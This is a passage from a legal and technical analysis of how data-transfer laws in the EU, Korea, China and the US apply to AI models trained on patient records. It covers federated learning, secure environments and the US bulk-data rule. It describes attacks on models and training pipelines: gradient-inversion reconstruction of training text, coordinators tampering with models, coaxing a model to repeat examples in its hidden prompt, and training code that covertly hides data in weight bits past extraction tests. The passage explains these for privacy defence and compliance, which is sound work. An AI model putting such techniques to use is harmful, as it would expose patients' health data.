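- **The model searches the hospital's records.** Many assistants look up documents before they answer. If American staff can ask about current patients, they have remote access to the records, and the model is only the means of reaching them.
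- **The answers are about the partner's own patients.** An American doctor might paste in a patient's notes and ask for a summary. If the French group handles those notes as the partner's processor, the EDPB treats sending the summary back as a transfer, although the data came from the United States in the first place.
- **The letters are in the prompt.** Developers sometimes include a few real examples in the hidden instructions that the system adds to each question. Users may be able to make the model repeat them.

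Whether a transfer takes place also depends on who employs the American staff. If a doctor employed by the French group uses the model at a conference in Chicago, there is no transfer, as with the Polish employee in India. Her access to patient data would be a transfer if she worked for an American subsidiary of the group instead.

### Putting the weights online

Neither the EDPB's criteria nor a judgment twenty years older clearly settles Case D. In the late 1990s, Bodil Lindqvist made web pages about her colleagues at a Swedish church, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Prosecutors charged her with, among other things, transferring personal data abroad without permission. In *Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that putting the data on a page hosted within the EU was not a transfer, even though people all over the world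 could read it.

The Court gave several reasons, some of which fit a hospital's model better than others. It observed that Lindqvist's pages were not sent to anyone automatically. A reader abroad had to connect to the internet and look for them, and the data then came through the hosting company's computers, not directly from Lindqvist. Someone who downloads weights also has to fetch them, so this reason applies to case D with little adjustment.

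The Court also noted that the data protection directive, adopted in 1995, had no rules for the internet, and it would not assume that legislators had meant "transfer" to cover web pages. That reason is much weaker under the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, when legislators knew that web pages were accessible worldwide. But they also knew about *Lindqvist* and chose not to overrule it.

The Court was most concerned that, if every upload were a transfer to every country with internet access, a single country with inadequate protection would oblige member states to keep all personal data off the web. The effect on open-weight models would be similar, because a developer cannot sign contracts with unknown people in 190 countries and so could hardly ever publish a model that was not anonymous.

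Under the EDPB's criteria, by contrast, publishing a file online could count as a transfer, because publishing "makes it available" and the universities and companies abroad that download it can be controllers. But the criteria also require an importer, and it is odd to call a downloader one when the exporter may never learn that it exists. Where the two conflict, *Lindqvist* prevails until the Court revisits it, because it is a judgment and the criteria are guidance. A hospital group that puts weights on its own French website can therefore rely on *Lindqvist*, with some risk.

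That protection is narrow, because the Court ruled only on pages hosted in the EU. Developers usually publish weights on a specialised platform. If an American company runs the platform and stores the files in the United States, the group is sending them to a known importer, much as in case B, even before anyone downloads them. Some developers also require people to register and get approval before downloading. Approving a named laboratory in Boston looks much more like granting access to a chosen recipient than like publishing a web page.

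Winning on this point did not mean that Lindqvist was free to publish. The Court held that the directive still applied to her pages and that the foot injury was health data. The hospital group would likewise have to meet the GDPR's other conditions for health data and respect medical confidentiality before it published recoverable diagnoses. A regulator could order it to take the model down without deciding whether there had been a transfer.

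### Scraping European websites from abroad

An American developer that copies French web pages to train a model in California has moved a great deal of personal data out of Europe, but this may not legally count as a transfer, because no exporter sent the data. The EDPB considers that there is no transfer when people give their data directly to a foreign company, because those people are not controllers or processors. A website operator usually is a controller, but under *Lindqvist* it does not make a transfer merely by publishing a page on a European server.

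The developer may still be subject to the GDPR, because Article 3(2) extends it to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. France's CNIL relied on the monitoring rule in 2022 when it fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system from photographs scraped from the web. The €20 million fine was for processing personal data without a legal basis and failing to respect people's rights, not for a transfer.

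Scraping text for a language model is less obviously monitoring. But if the developer offers its chatbot to people in France, the GDPR covers processing related to that offer. That probably includes training, even if it finished before the developer had any European customers, because the developer is offering them the trained model.

If the GDPR applies, it covers the scraping itself, regardless of what the model later memorizes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted for consultation in July, treats the collection, storage, organisation and retrieval of personal data as separate processing operations. The EDPB expects developers to set precise collection criteria, filter out certain kinds of data and exclude sites that clearly object to scraping.

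Under the EDPB's criteria, a transfer can happen afterwards if a developer subject to the GDPR hands the scraped text to a separate cloud company in the United States. This is true even if both companies are American and the text never returns to Europe. According to JD Supra, a company with no European office must comply with Chapter V if Article 3(2) covers its processing.

The rules are awkward for publishers. A French newspaper that sells its archive to the developer needs a transfer contract for the personal data in it, because the newspaper is sending a file abroad, but neither party needs one if the developer takes the same articles from the newspaper's website without asking.

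### Korea's order to destroy a model

South Korea's privacy regulator has gone further than any European regulator in acting against a model after an unlawful transfer. The case involved Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service that Apple customers could use in the App Store, and Alipay, which processed the payments for Apple. Alipay built a model that scored how likely each customer was to have enough money in their account.

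According to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), Kakao Pay sent Alipay data on 16 million users three times in 2018 to help build the model. It then sent data every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people in total. The files included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances and how many recent payments each user had made. Kakao Pay did not get proper consent, and it also sent data on Android users, who had no connection with Apple's scores.

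The commission imposed penalties of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) on Kakao Pay and 2.4 billion won on Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model. It reasoned that Alipay had built the model on personal information that was unlawfully provided and transferred across borders, and that destroying the model would address the root cause. Its announcement cites no evidence that the model had memorized anyone's balance, and this reasoning would not require any.

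This is therefore a version of case A, in which the data crossed the border before the model was trained, so it doesn't support the claim that sending weights abroad is a transfer. But if the French group sent its letters to Boston unlawfully and its partner trained a model on them, a regulator that followed Korea's reasoning could demand the model's destruction, even if every attempt to extract the letters from it had failed. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* contrasts this with Europe, where authorities have so far concentrated on the underlying data. However, the EDPB's 2024 opinion accepts that a regulator may order the erasure of a model.

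The PIPC does not order companies to delete a model after every unlawful transfer. In April 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to stop such transfers and delete the data the company had already exported, but IAPP mentions no order to destroy a model.

Kakao Pay challenged its penalty, arguing that it had only outsourced a task to Alipay as its contractor and so did not need consent. The Seoul Administrative Court rejected this argument on 11 June 2026. The Asia Business Daily reports in *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* that the court found Alipay was working for Apple, which used the scores to decide whether to approve payments and how to bill them. Edaily quotes the court as also saying that Kakao Pay had sent data about customers who did not use Apple's services. Lee (2026) reports in *KakaoPay takes Alipay data-transfer case to appellate court in South Korea* that the company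 has appealed.

People in the Korean industry told The Asia Business Daily they feared the ruling would reach AI suppliers that use customers' data in their own algorithms. A hospital's partner could reasonably fear the same. A data centre is a contractor if it follows the hospital's instructions to train a model and then hands the model over. If it keeps the model for its own products, it is pursuing its own purposes and will usually need a separate legal basis.

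### China's rules on sending personal information abroad

China restricts exports of personal information according to how many people are affected and how sensitive the information is. Under its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, an ordinary company counts the people whose information it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year:

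| Information sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information about 10,000 people or more, or other information about more than 1 million | A government security assessment |
| Sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people, or other information about 100,000 to 1 million | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
| Non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people | None of these three |

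Because health information is sensitive, a Chinese hospital that sent letters about 300,000 patients to an American data centre would need a security assessment. If it sent only the weights of a model trained on those letters, and testers could recover passages about 240 patients, the requirement would depend on which patients were counted. The hospital would need an assessment if everyone in the training data counted, but a standard contract if only the 240 whose information is in the file did. The second count fits the rules better, since they refer to people whose information goes abroad.

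The hospital could avoid both by showing that the weights hold only anonymised information, but the Chinese definition, as written, requires that such information identify no one and be impossible to restore. Chinese law does not limit this test, as European law does, to means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, so a Chinese regulator could take a faint trace of personal data in the weights more seriously than a French one would.

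Remote access counts as an export in China too. The Cyberspace Administration's filing guidance covers data stored in China that people abroad can query, retrieve or download. For hosted models, the 2024 provisions are more lenient than the EDPB in one respect. They exempt a company that receives foreign personal information, processes it in China and sends the result back, as long as it adds no Chinese personal information. This exemption was not written with AI models in mind, but it would apply if an American doctor had a model in Shanghai summarise a patient's notes, unless the summary included details about a Chinese patient that the model had memorized.

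These rules protect personal information. Separate Chinese controls on exporting algorithms can apply to a model that holds none.

### Regulators that have addressed weights

Denmark's data protection authority has come closest to ruling on the export of weights. It let Sønderborg municipality publish its language model, which anyone abroad could then download, because it found that the model was not personal data. By that reasoning, the downloads could not be transfers of personal data. Japan's regulator reaches the same result for parameters that no longer correspond to a particular person. The EDPB's opinion implies the opposite for any model that fails its anonymity test.

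No data protection authority has yet publicly penalised an organisation for exporting weights alone. In the TikTok case, staff in China viewed users' data rather than a model trained on it, and in the Alipay case, the company received the personal data itself. If an exporter could not document that its model was anonymous, a European regulator might be able to bring the first such case without extracting any personal data from the weights.

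## Training where the data is and moving only the model

Hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the weights. In a secure research environment, an outsider brings a model into a closed computer system, trains it on the records there, and can take it out only after staff have checked it. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, expects the EU to move towards federated infrastructure over the next five years, with high-risk health data stored locally or separately from foreign data.

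In both designs, the patient letters stay where they are, but updates and trained models cross borders. People often recommend these designs on the ground that the data never leaves, which is true only if nobody can recover the letters from the updates or models.

### One round of federated learning

Suppose the French hospital group trains its 8-billion-parameter model with a hospital in Munich and its partner in Boston, which also runs the coordinating server. The steps below follow *Federated Learning* (2025), a paper by the EDPS and Spain's data protection authority.

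| Step | What crosses a border |
|---|---|
| 1. Boston sends out the current weights | The weights, from the US to France and Germany |
| 2. Each hospital computes an update from its own letters | Nothing |
| 3. The French group and Munich send their updates to Boston | One update from France and one from Germany, both to the US |
| 4. Boston averages the three updates and changes the weights | Nothing |
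| 5. Boston sends out the new weights | Weights shaped by all three hospitals' letters, from the US to France and Germany |

The hospitals repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is good enough.

Only updates leave France, as in case E, but Boston builds the whole model from them. When training ends, Boston holds the same kind of file that the group would have sent in case B, including anything the model has memorized about French patients. The group therefore still has to test the finished model, as well as the updates.

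An update is much larger than the letters it summarizes. It contains a number for every weight, so for this model it takes up about 16 gigabytes. Three 500-word letters take up about 9 kilobytes, less than a millionth as much.

### Reconstructing text from an update

Boston knows which weights it sent to France and which update came back. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed how an attacker can work backwards from these. The attacker makes up a random example, calculates the update it would have produced, and adjusts the example until its update matches the real one. In symbols, the attacker looks for the example *x* that minimises

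‖update(*x*) − real update‖²

Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. Their attack worked on batches of up to 8 images, each no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. They made the attack easier by using untrained networks and, for the images, modifying the network.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to trained networks of realistic depth. Its version compared only the direction of the two updates, not their size. Most of the reconstructions from an update averaged over 100 small images were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the original object.

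An attacker may be able to learn sensitive information from a model update without reconstructing the training example. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that when a model learns to sort examples into classes, an update can reveal an example's class with certainty. If a hospital trains a model to read scans, the class may be the patient's diagnosis.

Text was harder to recover than images at first, because an attacker can adjust a guess at a pixel gradually but not a guess at a word. *DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that avoids this problem by testing every token in the model's vocabulary. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and part of the update consists of weighted sums of the lists for the tokens in the batch. The attacker checks which tokens' lists could have gone into those sums, then uses the model's next layer to put the tokens in order.

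The test stops working when the batch has about as many tokens as each list has numbers, because then almost any token could fit. Larger models use longer lists, so their updates expose larger batches. The table shows how much of the wording the attack recovered from batches of film-review sentences.

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 (768 numbers per token) | Llama 2 7B (4,096 numbers per token) |
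|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 98% | 100% |
| 64 | 3% | 98% |
| 128 | 0% | 99.7% |

The smallest Llama 3.1, which is the same size as the hospital group's model, also uses 4,096 numbers per token. If a patient letter takes about 1,000 tokens, this attack could recover a batch of three letters but not five. Developers who train a model from scratch use far larger batches. Labrak and colleagues used 2.1 million tokens per step for their Nantes models, about 500 times the limit. But a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on one or two processors may well use batches of a few letters.

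Reconstruction attacks may also start to work on longer texts and larger batches. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack designed for these cases, where earlier methods weaken. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that a larger batch does not by itself guarantee privacy, which also depends on the size and structure of the update.

Hospitals often train for many steps before sending anything, so the coordinator sees only the total change to the model. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this practice resisted the matching attack on images, even when the attacker knew the training settings. Hospitals that train on text can't rely on this protection, because the *DAGER* attack still recovered about 95 percent of the wording after GPT-2 had trained on the same 16 sentences ten times.

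Sending a smaller update does not reliably protect the training data either. Many developers freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, recovered more than 99 percent of the wording from batches of up to 128 short sentences. Their attack requires an adapter immediately after the model's input layer and does not carry over directly to other designs. The *DAGER* attack recovered about 95 percent with LoRA, another common type of adapter.

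In all these experiments, the attacker follows the rules and only studies what it receives. A coordinator that tampers with the model before sending it out can reconstruct the training data much better. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that adds a layer designed to keep the examples separate. It recovered at least 60 of 64 images exactly, even when all 64 were in one batch. The French group could detect such a layer by inspecting the model before training it.

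### Masks and noise

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the coordinator but reveals the total. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a set of random numbers, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the three masks, Boston's server receives:

- from France: update + *a* + *c*
- from Munich: update − *a* + *b*
- from Boston: update − *b* − *c*

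Each masked update looks like random noise, but when the server adds them up, the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates remains. The model therefore loses almost no accuracy. The method requires extra communication, and the hospitals need a procedure for when one of them drops out halfway through a round. Zhu and colleagues objected in 2019 that the method works only on whole numbers, but developers can round the updates with little loss.

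Masks hide much less when only a few hospitals take part. Boston knows its own update and can subtract it from the total. If it were working with the French group alone, this would reveal the French update exactly. With Munich also taking part, Boston gets the sum of the French and German updates, which it can attack as one larger batch. Guo and colleagues also describe LOKI, an attack in which the coordinator sends each hospital a differently altered model so that it can separate their contributions despite the masks.

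The French group could get similar protection without masks by running the coordinating server itself. Boston would then receive only the new weights after each round and would never see a separate French update. It could still work out the average update by comparing the weights from one round to the next, and then subtract its own share.

When each hospital adds noise, the random numbers do not cancel, so they protect the total as well, but they can make the model worse. Zhu and colleagues stopped their own attack only with enough noise to cut an image model's accuracy from 76.3 to 45.3 percent. With less noise, accuracy was 73.3 percent, but the attack still worked.

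*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) found a milder trade-off for text. Its attacks targeted Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, and used 16-token passages.

| Passages in the batch | Wording recovered without noise | Wording recovered with the most noise tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 19.4% |

A hundredth of that noise had reduced the *DAGER* attack's success to zero, so a defence that stops one attack may fail against the next. But the model's accuracy on a quiz hardly changed until the noise was more than ten times the highest level in the table. Kalikman and colleagues did not include levels that high in their main tests of the newer attack, so a hospital might still find a noise level that blocks it without harming the model.

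Another defence is to set the smallest numbers in the update to zero. Zhu and colleagues found that doing this to more than about 20 percent of the numbers defeated their attack. Chen and colleagues found that differential privacy worked better than this against their own attack, but made their model significantly worse.

### Whether an update is personal data

The EDPS and the Spanish authority advise against assuming that updates are anonymous. They tell each controller to check case by case, when designing the system, whether anyone could extract information about a person in the training data from what the hospitals exchange. The EDPS paper is a technical briefing, not official policy. The UK ICO's guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies similarly warns that someone who sees individual updates may be able to recover personal information.

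The paper rates the risk lower than the experiments on text justify. It says that reconstruction is complicated, will work for only a fraction of the training data, and may be impossible in most cases. That is fair for large batches, but the *DAGER* attack had recovered whole batches of short sentences a year before the paper. Recovering even a fraction of the data may be enough to make an update personal data. If regulators apply the EDPB's test for models to updates, an update will count as anonymous only if the chance of extraction is insignificant for every patient.

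*AI and federated learning*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists as an advantage that only aggregated updates cross borders, "minimizing exposure to transfer restrictions", but warns that locally trained models may still contain personal data. An aggregated update falls outside the transfer rules only if aggregation has made it anonymous. If the French group sends Boston an unmasked update computed from three letters, and Boston can run a published attack on it, the group has made those letters available abroad almost as surely as if it had emailed them. If the group instead joins other hospitals in sending a masked update computed from thousands of letters, it has a good argument that it transferred no personal data in that round.

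The group would have to make that argument for every round. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers now study leakage that builds up over many rounds. Even without such an attack, small risks add up. If each round had a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a patient, and the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one exposure in 1,000 rounds would be

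1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

### Bringing the model to the records

If the hospital group uses a secure research environment, it sends nothing abroad during training. Boston supplies an open-weight model and the code to train it, the environment runs the code on pseudonymised letters in France, and staff check the trained model before they release it.

This arrangement avoids a transfer during training only if nobody in Boston can read the letters remotely. If Boston's researchers only submit code, they receive nothing until output leaves the environment. Staff should also check error messages and training logs, which sometimes contain text the software was processing.

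Checking a model is much harder than checking the usual results of medical research. Staff can check a table of statistics for small counts and refuse to release, say, a row that describes only three patients. They can't inspect 8 billion weights that way, so they have to run extraction tests.

Extraction tests look for accidental memorization and can miss data that someone has hidden on purpose. In 2017 Congzheng Song and colleagues showed that whoever writes the training code can make a model secretly store its training data, for instance in the last binary digit of each weight, with little effect on accuracy. One hidden bit in each of 8 billion weights is 1 gigabyte, enough for a quarter of the Nantes reports without compression. Prompting the model would not reveal this data. Whoever runs an environment that accepts outside code therefore has to review that code, and can also round the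 weights to destroy anything hidden in the last digits.

### What may leave the environment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) sets up the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records across the EU and reusing them for purposes such as research. The rules on reuse apply to most kinds of data from March 2029. According to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es, users will normally receive anonymised data. Those who can justify needing pseudonymised data must work on it inside a secure environment and may not download or copy it.

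Article 73 of the regulation lets users download only non-personal health data, such as anonymised statistics. It does not mention trained models, so whether users can download one depends on whether weights can be personal data. If Hamburg is right that they never are, the article would not restrict model downloads. On the EDPB's view, users could download an anonymous model but not one from which someone could realistically recover a patient's diagnosis.

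For a model that fails the anonymity test, this rule is stricter than the GDPR's rules on transfers. In case B, the hospital group might lawfully send such a model to Boston under a transfer contract, but a user of the Health Data Space could not take it out of the environment, even to a laboratory in Lyon.

An anonymous model may also face restrictions if it is sent outside the EU. Article 88 treats some non-personal health data as highly sensitive if sending it there creates a risk of re-identification by means beyond those reasonably likely to be used, for example because very few people have the disease. If regulators treat model weights as health data, a model trained on records of a rare disease could pass the ordinary anonymity test and still need extra protection before it is sent to Boston.

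British researchers have more experience with releasing models, because the UK has used secure environments for health research for years. In 2022, GRAIMATTER, a UK project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations on when to release trained models from these environments. It advised staff to assess the disclosure risk first, partly by simulating attacks such as membership inference, and it produced software for this. The risk depends partly on the type of model. A support vector machine, an older kind of model that sorts records into groups, stores some of its training records in the model file, so anyone who opens the file can read them without an attack.

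These recommendations predate the widespread use of large language models in medicine, and testing an 8-billion-parameter model takes far more computing than testing the models researchers typically used then. If staff are not satisfied that a model is safe to release, they can keep the weights in the environment and let Boston query the model there, as in case C.

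## United States limits on sensitive data reached through a model

A hospital that keeps a model trained on patient data in its own country may still give a foreign partner access to that data by letting the partner query the model. A US Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive data covers this possibility, using a chatbot as its example. Because the rule is meant to protect national security, it excludes small leaks that European law would regulate but covers records that European law would treat as anonymous.

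The Department of Justice (2025) published the rule in January 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and some audit and reporting duties followed in October. Suppose a hospital group in Ohio trains an 8-billion-parameter model on letters about 300,000 patients and wants to work with a hospital in Shanghai.

### Covered persons and bulk data

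The rule lists six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It restricts dealings with their governments and with covered persons. The codified text, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, puts these people and companies in that group:

- foreign companies based in a country of concern or organised under its laws;
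- foreign companies at least half owned by such a country or by covered persons;
- foreigners who work for any of these, or who live mainly in a country of concern;
- anyone the Attorney General designates.

The Shanghai hospital and a French engineer in Paris who works for a Chinese company are both covered persons. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio is not one unless the Attorney General has designated her.

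For most data, the rule applies only to bulk amounts, which means data about more than a set number of Americans.

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three related types of molecular data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
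| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The count covers everything that passes between the same two parties in 12 months, and the lowest applicable threshold applies to a mixed dataset. No minimum applies to location data from listed government sites, or to sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

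The rule also depends on the kind of deal. Selling data or licensing access to it is called data brokerage.

| Arrangement with the Shanghai hospital | Bulk health data | Bulk genomic data |
|---|---|---|
| Data brokerage | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A service contract, job or investment that gives access | Allowed under federal security requirements | Prohibited |
| Joint research without payment or anything else of value in return | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

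### Why anonymised records count

Bulk data still counts as bulk data if the hospital has anonymised, pseudonymised or encrypted it. When several companies and researchers objected, the Department of Justice replied that an adversary can often re-identify people by combining anonymised datasets. It added that records can be useful to an adversary even when nobody can tell whose they are. For example, they may show which diseases a population is vulnerable to, and the department fears that genomic data could help a hostile state develop biological weapons.

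Under the US rule, a case history counts even if nobody could recognise the patient, so the Ohio group has to count more than a French hospital would when it tests its model. The French group's hypothetical test found recognisable passages about 240 patients, but under the US rule the same model might expose thousands of people. Standard medical phrasing would still not count, because it isn't about anyone.

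Even thousands may be too few, because the threshold for health data is 10,000. The rule does not specify whether to count everyone in a model's training data or only the people whose records someone could extract from it. Counting only the people with extractable records fits better, since the rule regulates access to bulk data, and a partner who can recover 240 records has no access to the other 299,760. If that is right, the Ohio group could license Shanghai a model that would fail the EU's anonymity test.

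This result could change if some of the 240 letters included genetic test results. The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that genomic data includes an individual's genetic test results, so the lower threshold of 100 people might apply to the whole set.

### The chatbot example

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) includes an example in which a company headquartered in a country of concern has a subsidiary in the United States. The subsidiary trains a chatbot there on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The chatbot's main purpose is something else, but its answers can reproduce health data from its training. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company.

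The subsidiary breaks the rule by licensing the chatbot to its parent, which is a covered person. Training the chatbot does not break the rule, because a subsidiary organised solely under US law is a US person, even if a Chinese company owns all of it, and the rule generally does not cover dealings between US persons.

According to the example, a licence to use a chatbot does not necessarily involve access to bulk data. A subscriber cannot extract patient records from a model that has retained none. But the parent in the example can obtain health data by entering the right prompt, and the rule's definition of access includes "the ability to obtain" data. The parent therefore has access from the day its subscription starts, even if it never asks for health data.

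The licence is data brokerage, even if the contract does not mention data, because it is a commercial deal that gives the parent access to data it did not collect directly from the patients.

In case C, European transfer law leaves open whether users must actually receive the data in an answer. Under the US rule, it is enough that users are able to get it.

The Department of Justice also rejected a commenter's request to treat access through secure research environments more leniently than export. It answered that, for national security, access by a country of concern is the same as export to that country. Its *Data Security* page calls the whole programme "effectively export controls". If the Shanghai hospital paid to analyse the Ohio group's letters in such an environment, it would be no defence that the letters never left Ohio.

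### What the company should have known

The subsidiary is liable only if it acts knowingly, meaning that it knew or "reasonably should have known" what the chatbot could reveal to the parent. The example does not separate this from the question of whether the parent has access, which depends on what the chatbot can reveal.

The Department of Justice decides what a company should have known by considering the company's sophistication, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and whether the parties seem to have been trying to evade the rule. A company cannot protect itself by choosing not to test its model, because the department wrote the standard to cover people who deliberately avoid finding out. A developer that trains on patient records would also struggle to claim ignorance now that researchers have published successful extractions of data from similar models.

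One commenter objected to the example's assumption that the chatbot will reproduce its training data. The commenter argued that this reasoning could extend the rule to any technology vulnerable to attack or misuse, and that companies should be liable only for what they actually know. The department kept its standard and replied that the comment lacked factual detail.

The answer to the objection was inadequate because the example does not say how easy the data must be to extract. A chatbot that recites records on request is very different from one that reveals a record after 100,000 attempts by experts. EU law considers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use, but the US definition of access has no such limit. The knowledge standard partly makes up for this, since a company can hardly be expected to foresee an attack that nobody has invented yet.

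### A model that passes its tests

The department's clearest statement about models concerns a different example, about evading the rule. In that example, an online gaming company licenses an algorithm to the US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern so that the parent can access the training data. The draft described that data as "contained in the algorithm". Commenters said this was inaccurate and that a program that decides who sees an advertisement might not reveal the records it was trained on.

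The Department of Justice agreed and deleted the phrase. It said the core question is whether the program could reveal the bulk data used to train it. According to the department, licensing a program that could not reveal the data is lawful, and access to an algorithm trained on such data is not, by itself, access to the data. The department thus avoided the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB over what weights contain. The deletion does not help a seller whose model can reproduce patient records.

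If the Ohio group's model passes thorough extraction tests, the group has evidence that the model gives no access to bulk data and that, if it does, the group could not reasonably have known. The second point matters because no test can rule out every attack. But the department declined to promise that due diligence will protect a company from liability, saying this would be premature while practices vary so much. It has not specified a test, a number of attempts or an acceptable rate of leakage. If someone later published an attack that worked on the model, the group would have to reconsider Shanghai's subscription, because it could no longer say it didn't know.

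It is riskier if the model passes the tests only because a filter blocks its output. Under the codified text, a company must ignore "any security requirements" when deciding whether a deal involves access. That term refers to the measures a federal cybersecurity agency wrote for service contracts, jobs and investments, and the text does not say whether an ordinary output filter counts as one. The Ohio group would be safer if it tested with the filter off.

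Some models reveal facts without repeating any text from their training data. The Department of Justice says that bulk data does not include "inferences on their own". If a model predicts from a woman's age and job that she may have diabetes, that is an inference. If it outputs her diagnosis because it was trained on her letters, it is disclosing health data in new words. A hospital could tell the two apart as Ronaghi and colleagues did, by testing the model both on patients in its training data and on similar patients who were not.

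### Selling the weights or giving them away

None of the department's published examples describes an outright sale of weights to a covered person, but the reasoning in the chatbot example applies even more strongly to one. The Shanghai hospital would get everything a subscriber gets and could also attack the weights directly, as the American partner could in case B. A model that complies with the rule as a hosted service may therefore not comply once the buyer has the file.

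A contract that forbids extraction would not make the sale lawful. The Department of Justice says that no contract term can permit data brokerage with a covered person. If the Ohio group instead sold revealing weights to the French hospital group, it would have to make the French group promise by contract not to resell the data or give covered persons access to it. The Ohio group would also have to report any breach of that promise it knew of or suspected.

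According to the Department of Justice, the rule covers only commercial deals, in which someone gives payment or other valuable consideration. A shared interest in research, or the chance of writing a paper together, generally does not count as consideration. The Ohio group could therefore give Shanghai the same weights for free without breaking this rule, although US health privacy law might still prohibit it. If Shanghai offered its own model in return, that might count as consideration.

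An open-weight release involves no payment and no chosen recipient, so it appears to fall outside the ban on data brokerage even if thousands of people in China download the model. This is an odd result for a national security rule, since the rule prohibits selling even one subscription to one covered person. But a developer that also sold commercial licences to covered persons would be in the same position as the subsidiary in the example. The rule also prohibits transactions meant to evade it, which could cover a Chinese company paying for the release in order to get the data.

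Most general-purpose models are less of a problem, because the rule excludes data that is lawfully available to the public from government records or widely distributed media. A hospital that leaked its own letters through a model could not claim this exclusion, because the letters would not be *lawfully* public. The department has said it may extend the rule to related problems such as data scraping, but it did not mention open-weight models among them.

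### A model fine-tuned on genomes

Suppose the Ohio group fine-tunes a model on the genomes of 5,000 patients. The model reaches the bulk threshold if someone could recover genomic data about more than 100 of them from it. The group then could not hire a Shanghai company to maintain the model, even if the deal met the federal security requirements, because the rule bans every kind of covered deal that gives access to bulk genomic data.

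Testing such a model is harder than testing one trained on letters. Human genomes are almost identical, so a model can produce a long, correct stretch of DNA without having memorized any particular patient's, just as it can produce standard medical phrasing without having memorized a particular letter. Testers would have to look for rare variants, or for combinations of variants that only one patient has, and compare the results with those from a model that never saw that patient's genome.

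The rule also does not fully address the department's reasons for it. The department regulates anonymised genomes partly because an adversary could use them to learn about a whole population or to train AI systems for military use. A model that has learned patterns from those genomes could give an adversary some of the same knowledge without revealing any individual genome. Yet the department says that a model that cannot reveal its training data does not break the rule. To stop the export of what a model has learned, the US government would have to control the model itself, as the Commerce Department has done for some model weights.

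### Enforcement so far

For the rule's first 90 days, the Justice Department did not prioritize civil cases against anyone trying in good faith to comply. Steptoe (2025), a law firm, dates the start of enforcement to July 2025 and lists AI companies among those likely to be affected. No enforcement case under the rule appears to have become public since then.

The rule has barely changed. As of May 2026, the Department of Justice listed only a correcting amendment from April 2025 and an update to its published answers that September. Mondaq reports that the new answer explained how to report someone else's possible violation. The chatbot example keeps its original wording, and the questions about testing, filters and free releases remain unresolved. A company considering an actual transaction can ask the department for an advisory opinion.

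### NIH's pause on sharing genomic models

The Justice Department's rule exempts transactions under federal grants and contracts, so it does not cover much of American genomic research. Many researchers in this field use data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, which sets its own conditions. NIH keeps sensitive genomic data in controlled-access repositories, and researchers need its approval to use them. The University of Pittsburgh notes that NIH has also barred countries of concern from these repositories.

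NIH issued *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* on 28 March 2025. The notice classes a generative model trained on the human genomic data it covers, including the model's parameters, as a "Data Derivative", so the conditions for sharing the data also apply to the model. Researchers may train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval. They must give up the model when the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They may not enter the data into public AI tools.

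NIH explained that generative tools "may memorize and leak underlying data". That is a statement about what such models can do in general, and the ban does not depend on evidence about any particular one. The two US policies therefore treat the same model differently:

| Situation | Justice Department's rule | NIH's notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes every extraction test | The owner may license it to a covered person | Researchers may share it only with approved collaborators |
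| It could reveal the genomes of 50 people | Below the bulk threshold | The same restriction applies |
| The recipient works in the next building | Generally outside the rule | The recipient needs NIH approval |
| The owner gives it away | Generally outside the rule | The recipient needs NIH approval |

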